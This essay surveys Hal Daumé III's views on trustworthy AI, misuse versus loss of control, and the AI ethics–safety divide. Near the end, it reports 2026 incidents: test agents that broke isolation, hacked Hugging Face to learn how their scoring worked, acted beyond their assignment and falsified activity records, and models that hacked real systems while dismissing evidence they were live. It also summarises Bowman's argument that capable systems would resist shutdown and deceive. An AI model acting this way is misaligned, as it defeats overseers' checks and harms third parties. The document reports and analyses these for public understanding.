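# Hal Daumé III on Trustworthy AI, AI Safety and Existential Risk

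## Who Hal Daumé III is, and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Hal Daumé III is a professor of computer science at the University of Maryland who works on natural language processing, the part of AI research that deals with human language. He directs the federally funded Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS). "Trustworthy AI" roughly means AI that people have good reason to rely on when they stand to lose something, though funders and researchers use the label for different agendas.

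Since 2023 Daumé has also occasionally joined the argument about which dangers of AI deserve attention. Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI does to people now, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. Researchers in AI safety work on preventing serious harm from AI. In this argument, "AI safety" usually means the part of the field concerned with catastrophe and with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

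Daumé has said he does not belong to the existential-risk camp. He worries more about misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, than about loss of control, in which a system does harm by acting against the intentions of its developers or users, with no malicious person directing it. He does share one of that camp's concerns, that AI systems are underconstrained, meaning that an instruction leaves open much of what the system then does. This is part of the problem of alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, including what they leave unsaid.

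### From language technology to its effects on people

Daumé earned a degree in mathematical sciences at Carnegie Mellon University and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California, according to his Maryland Language Science Center profile, *Hal Daume III*. He has worked at the University of Maryland since 2010. He also worked for a time in the machine learning and fairness groups at Microsoft Research in New York, where he was a senior principal researcher, according to his own biography. In 2018 he and Katherine Heller were the first diversity and inclusion chairs of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and in 2020 he and Aarti Singh were programme chairs of ICML, another main conference.

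Much of his technical research is about how a machine can learn from the people who use it. In *Hal Daumé III is a Language Person*, an interview in the magazine Roadmap, he gave the example of software that translates speech while people talk. If it turns an English sentence into nonsense in German, the listener will ask the speaker to say it again. The software could in principle take that request as a sign that its last translation failed, without anyone having to rate it. He also wants household robots to learn from their users, so that an elderly parent can teach one a new task in whatever way comes naturally.

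Daumé gave the fullest account of his change of direction in AI or Not's *Hal Daumé, Amy Cyphert and Pamela Isom*, a podcast that Isom recorded before an audience at the February 2025 TRAILS conference in Washington. He said he had started out as "very strongly a technical AI person", and almost all of his work went into building new technology. Then AI spread beyond academia as recommender systems, the software that picks the next song or video, brought it into daily life before chatbots did. His interests moved towards what the technology means for its users and for society. He had similarly told Roadmap a year or so earlier that, at some point in the previous five to ten years, things he had been building for fun began to affect the world. Both accounts describe a response to systems already in use, not to forecasts about future machines.

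His current papers fit that description. As of November 2026, Daumé's homepage lists a paper on how résumé summaries that vary with a candidate's name destabilise language models' hiring decisions. In another project, Lovely-Frances Domingo, Daumé and colleagues interviewed volunteer moderators of two Reddit forums, one for history questions and one for legal advice, about the values in their work, then compared those values with what language models can do. The models seemed well suited to helping with sensitive content and putting posts in context, but much of the work of building a community proved hard to support. This kind of research aims at augmentation, which means building AI to help people do their tasks, rather than automation, which does the tasks without them.

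### TRAILS and AIM

The University of Maryland announced TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI, on 4 May 2023, in Ventsias's *UMD to Lead New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law* (2023). The National Science Foundation (NSF) provided $20 million in partnership with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Seven new AI institutes shared $140 million in that round, according to the university's press release, *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law*. Maryland leads TRAILS, and George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell take part. NIST described the goal as shifting AI practice from being driven mainly by technological innovation to being driven by ethics, human rights and support for communities whose voices have been marginalised.

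The institute divides its research into four areas. In participatory design, researchers involve the people a system will affect in deciding what it should do. The methods area is the technical work of building systems that match those decisions. In sense-making, researchers study how people come to understand an AI system and decide whether to rely on it. In governance, they work on the rules and institutions that hold developers to account.

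Daumé described the agenda more concretely when Carroll (2023) interviewed him for *Building AI You Can Trust*, an article in the university's magazine, *Terp*. He had read that Instagram's algorithm gave higher ratings to photos of people in more revealing clothes, and that users had begun to dress accordingly. He said this was not the end of the world, but that it showed a feedback loop between a system and its users' behaviour. TRAILS would ask how to design such loops to benefit society, how to inform people of a system's weaknesses, and how outsiders can audit it. He does not think engineers can answer these questions alone. On the podcast he said that he is not a sociologist, lawyer or governance expert, and that TRAILS gives him an excuse to work with people who are.

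In April 2024, the University of Maryland also launched a broader body, the Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute at Maryland (AIM). *UMD Launches Institute Focused on Ethical AI Development* (University of Maryland, 2024) described it as a hub for research and teaching across the campus. Daumé is its director, according to his college profile (University of Maryland, *Hal Daumé III*). In February 2026, the university introduced AIM's first five core faculty, who work in fields from philosophy to bioengineering (University of Maryland, 2026).

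### Two research communities and their quarrel

On 30 May 2023, less than four weeks after the TRAILS announcement, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by some of the field's leading experts. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The next day, a reply titled *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) appeared on the website fast.ai. It concedes that the year's advances may have raised the chance of a rogue system wiping out humanity, but argues that this does not make the risk a global priority, because other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. It also objects to the phrase "risk from AI" because it suggests an autonomous rogue agent and leaves out the people behind a system. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*,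 by Lajoie, Sridhar and others, compares the extinction scenario to a well-known Hollywood plotline.

Critics on the ethics side say that talk of extinction uses up limited public concern, research money and legislators' time while people who have lost a job or a mortgage to a biased system wait. The safety side's complaint is about the size of the harm. The essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, January 2026) argues that all other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct, and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. On this reasoning, effort that goes to smaller harms first is misdirected.

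Neither argument does much to refute the other. Someone can accept that present harms are certain and that extinction would be worse than any of them, and still not know which to prioritize. That depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how soon it could come, and whether work on one problem takes away from work on the other, an assumption behind both complaints.

Governments have moved away from existential risk and then been pressed to return to it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) noted the shift at that year's AI summit in Paris. It welcomed the change for the time being but warned that protective measures would become necessary as systems approached human-level intelligence. Warnings had grown stronger by September 2026, when Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano,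 a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Scepticism also persisted. In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, recorded the 78th episode of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* (2026), a podcast that challenges inflated claims about AI.

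The names of the two camps are in dispute. "Safety" is an ordinary word, and people in AI ethics have a fair claim to it. Daumé used it in their sense in the University of Maryland's *Hal Daumé III Navigates the Risks and Ethical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where he said a "safer society with AI" begins with engaging the people the technology affects most. Status is also at stake. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out that each community polices who counts as doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and which problems deserve funding.

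### What the two literatures contain

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, both at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to measure how far apart the two fields are. They collected 3,550 papers up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings since 2018 of the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from an earlier survey and gathered 1,397 more from a list of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. They listed 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories.

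The ethics papers deal mainly with discrimination and exclusion, and their most common subject is bias in automated decisions. The safety papers most often deal with systems whose designers specified or measured the wrong thing. Some subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics researchers pay much attention to workplace management by algorithm, or to people who have no way to contest an automated decision. Self-improving AI and collusion between AI agents are subjects for safety researchers.

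Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- systems that nobody can interpret or explain
- wrongly specified requirements and capabilities
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- weak governance
- opaque training data
- data that changes after training
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers can study the same subject for different purposes. For example, ethics researchers want explanations so that someone can be held responsible when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. The most striking overlap in remedies was work on learning human values and preferences. The two groups differed most in method, since ethics researchers often design systems with the people affected and safety researchers almost never do.

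Daumé is hard to place on one side of this map. The participatory work at TRAILS is typical of AI ethics. His main worry is misuse, which now concerns both fields, though ethics researchers took it up mostly from 2024. He shares with the existential-risk camp a concern about how to convey to a machine what people expect of it. That concern is close to the work on human values, where the two literatures overlap most.

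Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of handling the dispute and use these results to argue for one of them. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, people decline to discuss their differences. In compartmentalised coexistence, the two groups share a conference or a committee but talk past each other, with fairness left to one and alignment to the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, in which researchers state their disagreements openly and collaborate where they can. They think researchers should start with "bridging problems" such as the seven above, because two people can work on the same problem without first agreeing about philosophy. They hope this will bring the communities closer together.

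The evidence shows that the fields share topics, but it cannot show that this softens a disagreement over priorities, and the two researchers say they set aside differences in philosophy, funding and community. Their sampling also affects the results, because they chose ethics papers by conference and safety papers largely by laboratory. The laboratories include Google Research, Meta and OpenAI, so a good deal of general engineering on robustness counts as "safety". They left out blog posts, although much of the safety debate takes place there. They also found that the language of the two literatures grew more alike over time, with safety papers moving towards ethics, but they caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform.

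### What Daumé has said, and where

Daumé appears never to have written an essay on existential risk or on the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. The evidence for his views comes from interviews, reports of events and posts on Bluesky. On 4 March 2025, for example, he posted a comparison of two versions of the research plan for AISIC, the consortium of outside organisations that NIST set up around its AI Safety Institute. The new version omitted "safety", "fairness" and autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself. Later that year he spoke at a Washington Post summit in New York, which Maryland Today covered in *‘Make AI a Force That Is Uplifting for All,’ UMD Leaders Urge*.

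| Date | Source | Form | What he said that bears on the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | University of Maryland profile | News story with quotations | Misuse is "a significant concern"; names election interference and hacking |
| 14 September 2023 | Carroll, in *Terp* | Short question-and-answer piece | Not in the "doom-and-gloom crowd"; expects unintended consequences in everyday settings |
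| By 28 February 2024 | Roadmap | Edited interview | Rejects the existential-risk camp; worries about misuse; agrees that AI systems are underconstrained |
| 3–4 February 2025 | AI or Not | Live podcast | Wants AI research to aim at augmentation over replacement |
| March to May 2025 | Daumé, on Bluesky | Short posts | Changes to the AISIC plan; a cancelled grant; cuts to science funding |
| 23 September 2025 | Maryland Today | Report of a panel | Humanity should be at the centre of AI development |

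Most of the evidence here comes from the Roadmap interview, whose date is approximate. UMIACS's *Hal Daumé III Is a Language Person* (2024), a notice from his university's computing institute, publicized it on 28 February 2024. The interviewer mentions "recent drama at OpenAI", presumably the board's brief dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023, so the conversation probably took place that winter. Roadmap edited the interview for length and clarity.

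Both Carroll and the Roadmap interviewer brought up *The Terminator* before Daumé said anything about doom, so he was answering the film's version of the worry. It would be unfair to read a few spoken sentences as his considered rebuttal of a particular safety researcher's argument, because he was not responding to one.

No 2026 statement by Daumé on existential risk, or on the dispute between the two communities, seems to be public. He had an obvious occasion for one in May, when he sat on a panel at the Senator Theatre in Baltimore after a screening of the documentary *The AI Doc*. In the film, according to Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026), the director Daniel Roher, soon to be a father, grapples with the perils and promises of AI. Daumé's homepage lists the event, but no record of his remarks has surfaced. His last known comments on existential risk are therefore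 the ones he gave Roadmap, more than two years before Christiano's warning.

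## Why Daumé rejects the existential-risk case

Daumé made his objection in a few remarks across two interviews, one with Carroll in September 2023 and one with Roadmap a few months later. He never set them out as a single argument, but they fit together. He holds that AI systems harm people now and that everyone ought to do something about it. He sees no sign that a rogue AI is close, and he doesn't think remote possibilities deserve much worry. In his view, the real danger comes from people who misuse AI.

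### The argument as he made it

Daumé spent little time defending the claim about present harms, which he told Roadmap was "undeniably true". He said some of these problems need more research, some need people to commit to good practices they already know, and some probably need new regulation or enforcement of existing rules.

In the interview with Carroll, his main example was recommender systems, which he called the biggest AI technology most people deal with daily. He said they had promoted genocide in extreme cases, but also shape society in less noticeable ways, such as the feedback loop he had read about on Instagram. He thought AI was most likely to go wrong through unintended consequences in everyday settings like these.

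He was blunter about rogue machines, telling Roadmap that he saw "zero evidence" that anyone was even remotely close to an AI that decides people are in its way and kills them all. It baffled him that ChatGPT had people talking about killer robots when "we can barely get a robot arm to pick up a plate". He had been a little more cautious with Carroll, granting that something could go terribly wrong but adding that lots of things are remotely possible and "they're not worth spending much time worrying about".

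He worried instead about "a bad guy with an AI, not bad AI", and mentioned deepfakes, misinformation and hacking that threatens national security. In June 2023 he had given the University of Maryland a more specific example, spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular target. Such a message takes some research and skill with words, and he expected AI to let less skilled people run these campaigns.

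### What a lack of evidence can show

People who took extinction seriously in 2023 mostly agreed with Daumé about the AI systems of the time. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside worked at the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction that year. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), they conceded that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they described. They called this "cold comfort" because AI was developing so quickly that it might be too late to act once more advanced systems arrived.

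Both sides accepted that the danger was not visible yet. That is a good reason to think a catastrophe is more than a year away, since there should be some sign of one that close. But today's systems would look harmless whether or not a catastrophe was coming in fifteen years from systems that nobody has built yet.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe within fifteen years, and that a lack of warning signs today is 95% as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If they see no signs, they should lower their estimate to about 9.5%. These numbers are invented, but any similar numbers would give a similar result.

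Daumé's observation is therefore strong evidence that a rogue AI was not close in 2023, but weak evidence that one is improbable. The two claims are easy to confuse because "remote" can mean either far off or unlikely. But Daumé made the two remarks months apart and did not present either as following from the other.

How much time the problem deserves depends on how low the probability is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. Daumé gave no figure, so "remotely possible" could mean either probability.

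His position has a better defence, although he did not make it himself. Worry is useful only if it leads to work that lowers the risk, and it is hard to do useful work on a machine that does not exist. In 2023 that was a decent reason to begin with the harms people could already study.

### A forecaster who had been surprised

In the same two interviews, Daumé admitted that recent progress had surprised him. Soon after Microsoft released Bing Chat, he and a friend from Mexico were at a German's birthday party and asked it for a Mexican-German dessert. It suggested a Berliner, a kind of doughnut, filled with flan. He later searched the web and concluded that the idea was probably new. He told Carroll that two years earlier he would have said no such system was coming, and he told Roadmap that he would have said "No way" to image and video synthesis at that distance too.

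Daumé specializes in language technology, yet he could not foresee ChatGPT two years ahead, so his sense of what is far off deserves less weight than his account of what exists. The same applies to other people's forecasts, including forecasts of doom. His surprises do not show that a rogue AI is near, since writing recipes and making pictures are far from pursuing a goal against people's wishes, but both times he had underestimated what AI would be able to do.

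The robot arm is a weak argument for a different reason. Daumé himself told Roadmap that making a cup of coffee is much harder for a machine than playing chess. If AI's abilities are that uneven, clumsiness with a plate is weak evidence of what a system can do with text or code, including breaking into a computer or deceiving someone, neither of which requires hands.

### Bowman's case to language researchers

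Samuel Bowman came from the same field as Daumé and reached the opposite conclusion. He did early work on neural network models for text, then led an alignment research group at New York University from 2022 to 2024. He now works on technical AI safety at Anthropic, according to his website.

Bowman first appealed to his colleagues to be honest about what their systems could do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he argued that language researchers often play down their field's successes because they dislike the hype around it, and so make misleading or false claims about what the best systems can't do. He thought this hurt work on present harms, because researchers who understate what a system can do lose credibility when they warn about problems like biased résumé screening. He thought it also left people less ready for much larger effects later. Daumé's remark about the plate is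 a mild case of this habit, since he answered a worry about one of AI's strongest areas by pointing to one of its weakest.

Bowman set out the danger in *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*, a post he wrote for an NYU website when he was starting his group. Systems had already matched people on most of the language benchmarks that researchers had considered credible in 2018 or 2019. He wrote that another decade or so of progress at that pace could plausibly bring human-like behaviour in most language use, reasoning and planning. He explicitly left robotics out of this claim.

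Bowman expected people to set systems up to write a plan, carry out the steps and revise the plan as they learned more. He argued that almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off and if it has more money or power, so a capable enough system would have a reason to resist shutdown and acquire resources, by deception if necessary. His example was a system maximising profit on a product, which would be helped by coercing customers and overpowering regulators. On his account, the system could do this without hating people, as long as it was competent and too opaque for anyone to check its reasoning reliably.

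Daumé's one-sentence version, an AI that sees people as an impediment, is fairly close to this, but it leaves out the reason a system might come to see them that way. That reason has a weak point, because Bowman's claim is about systems that pursue a goal "arbitrarily well". Real systems pursue goals imperfectly, after training that is supposed to teach them what people will not allow, so how far the logic applies to them is an empirical question. In the NYU post, Bowman acknowledged that models of the time did not understand their own situation well enough for serious power-seeking or deception. He found this only partly reassuring, because it also made the problem harder to study.

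### Misuse can also be existential

Hendrycks and his co-authors sort catastrophic risks by their cause, and misuse comes first on their list.

| Category in Hendrycks and colleagues | Kind of cause | Some of their examples | Daumé in the two interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Engineered pandemics, propaganda, mass surveillance | His main worry, with less extreme examples |
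| AI race | Structural | Autonomous weapons, companies putting profit before safety | Does not raise it as a catastrophic risk |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | Leaked or stolen models, poor safety culture | Does not raise it as a catastrophic risk |
| Rogue AIs | Internal to the system | Flawed goals taken to extremes, deception, power-seeking | Sees "zero evidence" that it is close |

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their discussion of malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to end the world but lacked the means. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they fear that AI assistants could multiply that number many times. They consider an engineered pandemic a possible threat to humanity's existence.

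On this view, Daumé's "bad guy with an AI" is one of the ways an existential catastrophe could happen. His own examples are smaller, since a country can recover from a hacked network or a crooked election. He did not discuss in either interview whether a malicious person could use AI to do irreparable damage. If he thinks so, he is closer to the existential-risk camp than he sounds. Otherwise, he needs an argument about pathogens that does not rely on the state of robotics.

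The line between misuse and loss of control is also less clear than his slogan suggests. Hendrycks and his co-authors classify it as malicious use when someone deliberately releases an AI agent that nobody can control. Bowman adds, in a short statement for the Future of Life Institute, that developers may cause a catastrophic accident if they keep putting more capable systems into high-stakes settings without showing that they are reliable. This could happen without anyone intending harm or the system scheming.

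The distinction still matters for remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend countering misuse with better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. But restricting access does little good if the system causes the harm while its own developer is running it.

Their case also has weak points. They treat the chance of a catastrophic pandemic as proportional to the number of people able to cause one, although very few of those people would want to. They also argue that because world economic growth has accelerated before, AI might bring another great leap, and they say nobody can rule this out. Daumé was complaining about this kind of reasoning when he said that lots of things are remotely possible.

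### What other researchers think

When Bowman shared his 2021 paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, he said that most active language researchers did not seem to know the arguments about AI risk. He based this on a few conversations at conferences. He later posted the results of a survey under the title *Survey of NLP Researchers: NLP is contributing to AGI progress; major catastrophe plausible*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) The title suggests that a significant number of researchers in Daumé's own field were concerned about catastrophe before he gave his interviews, though it does not give the number.

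The argument reached a much bigger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that other researchers gave odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more.

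Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against. People who expect AI to be dangerous are also more likely to choose a career in alignment, so alignment researchers' estimates will tend to run high. Still, he works with the newest systems, and his estimate is not good publicity for the company that makes them.

Hubinger and Daumé disagree less about existing systems than one might expect. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. He fears that AI systems will improve themselves until they reach superintelligence. Daumé was talking about AI in 2023, and Hubinger about the ten years after 2026. Their disagreement depends on how fast AI will change, which Daumé did not try to estimate.

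### The attacks and break-ins of 2026

Daumé's worry about misuse has held up well. At the start of November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, because AI lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

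The weaknesses were all familiar, and the agency said the tools gave attackers no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), the agency had likewise judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them more efficient. Daumé expected something similar in 2023, although he put more emphasis on attackers who lack skill, while the agency emphasized speed and cost.

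The other events of the year are harder to fit into his account. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know about the break-in as it happened, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later let outside investigators study the episode on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

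Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. METR also found that agents had joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assignment, and that some had falsified parts of their activity records. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools to read it. They described those tools as often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the outline.

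In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. The company at first blamed the incidents mostly on this error, because the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated. It later concluded that the models had explained away good evidence to the contrary and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers reran parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

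No malicious person directed these attacks, so they count as loss of control, which Daumé had set aside in favour of misuse. The models involved were nothing like the machine he described to Roadmap. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. The models in both companies' tests had been told to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

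The OpenAI case does, however, resemble the mechanism in Bowman's argument on a small scale. The agents had an ordinary goal, people's checks stood in the way, and the agents worked to defeat the checks. That is still a long way from killing anyone. But "zero evidence" was much easier to say in 2023, when nobody had watched hundreds of agents do this together.

Daumé told Roadmap that if he had a magic wand, he would get people to stop worrying about autonomous systems and build ones that help people. Companies kept building autonomous agents, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in the experiments that led to the break-in. His remark to Carroll about unintended consequences describes what followed better than his line about bad guys does, though he was thinking of everyday products such as recommender systems.

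The incidents also suggest that a lack of warning signs is only limited reassurance. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and that could not be solved within its permitted scope.

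## What he means by trustworthy AI, and where it meets alignment

Daumé told Roadmap that trust roughly means being willing to turn something over to someone else "when there is a real risk to me", and that he doesn't need trust if he has nothing to lose. When he uses Google Maps, for example, he trusts it not to direct him into a river.

Researchers on automation have long used a similar definition. In 2004 Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty, according to *Verification Without Distrust* (2026). They wanted people to rely on a system only as far as its abilities justify. Daumé also allows for the possibility that trust is mistaken. He told Roadmap that TRAILS is trying to find out what people would need to know about a system to decide better whether to make themselves vulnerable to it. They might want to know whether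 it can signal that it is unsure, or show that it does not behave erratically.

He offered a newer definition at the institute's conference in March 2026, borrowed from a five-year-old who had told him that "trusted" means "is there to help me". Daumé took this to mean that a system is there to benefit the people who use it or are affected by it, according to GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026). This definition requires more than reliability. A map app that never sent anyone into a river but quietly routed drivers past shops that paid for the traffic would largely meet his first definition but fall well short of the child's.

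### The unknown truck driver

When an 18-wheeler passes Daumé on the highway, he trusts it not to change lanes and hit him, although he knows nothing about the driver. He told Roadmap that he trusts it because the driver had to get a licence and the manufacturer had to follow regulations when building the truck. There is also a number on the back to call if something goes wrong, and there is insurance.

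The licence and the regulations on how trucks are built keep some bad drivers and bad brakes off the road. The phone number lets a stranger report dangerous driving, and the insurance pays for damage afterwards. Daumé doesn't have to judge the driver himself, which would be hard to do at 60 miles an hour. He concluded that trust involves the user, the technology and "the social infrastructure that ensures some kind of accountability". Roads once had no stop lights, licences or seatbelts, and he thinks AI needs similar infrastructure, although it will be harder for institutions to keep up. TRAILS is still working on this, and its latest small projects examine how institutions deploy AI and how people come to trust it over time, according to Maryland Today (2026).

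The example explains well why an accurate system may not be enough, but trucking has advantages that AI lacks. Insurers can set prices from decades of similar accidents, and even after a terrible crash there are people left to change the rules. The driver also wants to get home alive and keep his licence, so the rules work partly through his own motives. Penalties for a harmful AI system fall on the company, which gives it a reason to make the system behave or to delay releasing it, but its engineers still have to work out how to make the system behave.

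Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from November 2026, emphasizes those engineers. Jonathan Barry writes in it that the public needs assurance that AI systems are safe and honest by design. Daumé's account has room for this, since his list includes how the truck is built, but regulators can require good brakes only because somebody knows how to make them.

### A say in the design

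Daumé also told Roadmap that people "are very unlikely to trust things that they have no say in". He complained that a couple of hundred demographically similar people at OpenAI were making decisions that affected a great many others. Decisions about norms and what behaviour people should expect concerned him most.

His own truck example counts against the general claim. Few motorists had a say in the rules for truck brakes, and most could not describe those rules, yet they let trucks pass. People can evidently trust an arrangement others made for them, at least if it has worked for years.

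A better argument for participation is that the people affected know things the designers don't. Michael Madaio, a research scientist at Google, gave an example at the March conference, as GW Today reported. Evaluators may rate an AI-generated picture of a place as accurate because the landmark is in the right country, but overlook mismatched cultural details or a harmful connotation. Madaio and his colleagues held community workshops in three South Asian countries to work out what "good enough" should mean, and identified five different measures.

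Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* and noted that many discuss aligning AI with humans in general, without naming a group, although groups hold different and sometimes conflicting values. Workshops can reveal these conflicts but can't settle them. Shen and colleagues favour combining people's views fairly, drawing on social choice theory, the formal study of group decisions. Daumé did not tell Roadmap how he would decide between two communities that wanted different things.

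### Helping people instead of replacing them

Daumé mainly asks other engineers to work on augmentation. On AI or Not in February 2025, he said that AI had been a study of automation since the 1950s. The Turing test was about whether a machine could pass for a person, and later projects were about whether one could play checkers or chess. He finds the aim of replacing people "kind of a boring perspective" and thinks it causes many of AI's problems.

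He gave a practical reason why the field keeps returning to automation. To replace a worker, a developer can record what she produces and train a system to reproduce it. Helping her requires knowing how she does the job, including which tools she uses and how she combines them. Her finished work doesn't contain that information, so somebody has to study how she works. Automation is therefore the easier project to start, even for a developer who isn't trying to put anyone out of work.

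This is a plausible explanation of the field's habits, though it doesn't show that augmentation is better for people. The difference may also be shrinking. Companies with popular chatbots now have huge records of people asking for help, which are closer to the data Daumé wanted. But those records cover only the parts of a job that people chose to type.

His other arguments are about work. He told Roadmap that a self-driving truck can drive, but truck drivers also repair their trucks, so a developer who tries to replace them with automation may misunderstand the job. He added that people like doing hard things. On the podcast he described a composer friend who had used AI to perform a piece with vocals that nobody could produce unaided. She also worried about what would happen once software wrote all the songs.

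As her mixed feelings suggest, the same technology can do both. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives the example of cars, which have fully automatic transmissions but also safety systems that work with the driver to watch the blind spots. Daumé accepts most of this. He told Roadmap that the two kinds of system need similar technology, and he is happy to automate the parts of a task that people dislike. He distinguishes augmentation by its aim, which is difficult to check from outside. He said an owner would celebrate tools that make employees 20% more efficient. An employer could use such a tool to get the same work from about a sixth fewer people, even if the tool's designers had meant only to help.

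### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also wants less autonomous systems, but his reason is fear of a catastrophe. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. According to Be Giant, he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build one. The Scientist AI is also meant to act as a guardrail for other AI systems.

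According to LawZero's website, the design depends on the idea that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another. In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical argument that such a predictor is safe. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), warned that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes can quietly become goal-directed.

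Bengio and Daumé are both wary of training machines to copy people. Daumé thinks it leads to products that replace workers, while Bengio thinks it may give machines goals that nobody chose. Their remedies therefore differ. Daumé would like an elderly parent to teach a household robot, which would act in the world all day. Bengio's Scientist AI is not meant to act in the world, but it could put human forecasters out of work without violating any of his principles.

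People disagree about whether the proposal would make anyone safer. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that Bengio has not thought through what would happen if the proposal succeeded, and that Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as an agent. This could happen if a developer asked an excellent predictor which action would best achieve some goal, then wrote a short program to carry out the answer.

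### The wintry scene

Daumé shares the existential-risk camp's concern that AI systems are underconstrained, and he explained it to Roadmap using the example of an image generator. Someone types five words and gets an elaborate picture, so the software must have chosen many details the person never mentioned. If someone asks for a wintry scene with a fireplace, adding a cat is probably fine but adding a naked person probably isn't, although the person ruled out neither. Nobody could list everything they expect, and Daumé asked what the point of the tool would be if they had to.

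He connected this with "shared common ground, or the alignment problem". Common ground is what two people can take for granted when they talk. A recipe can begin with "make béchamel sauce" if the cook knows how, but another cook needs to be told to melt butter and add flour. People who don't understand an instruction usually ask. Daumé would like machines to build common ground in a similar way, and he has worked on how people can use language to describe the same behaviour to an AI system at several levels of abstraction, according to the abstract of a talk he gave at SCAI, an AI centre at the Sorbonne.

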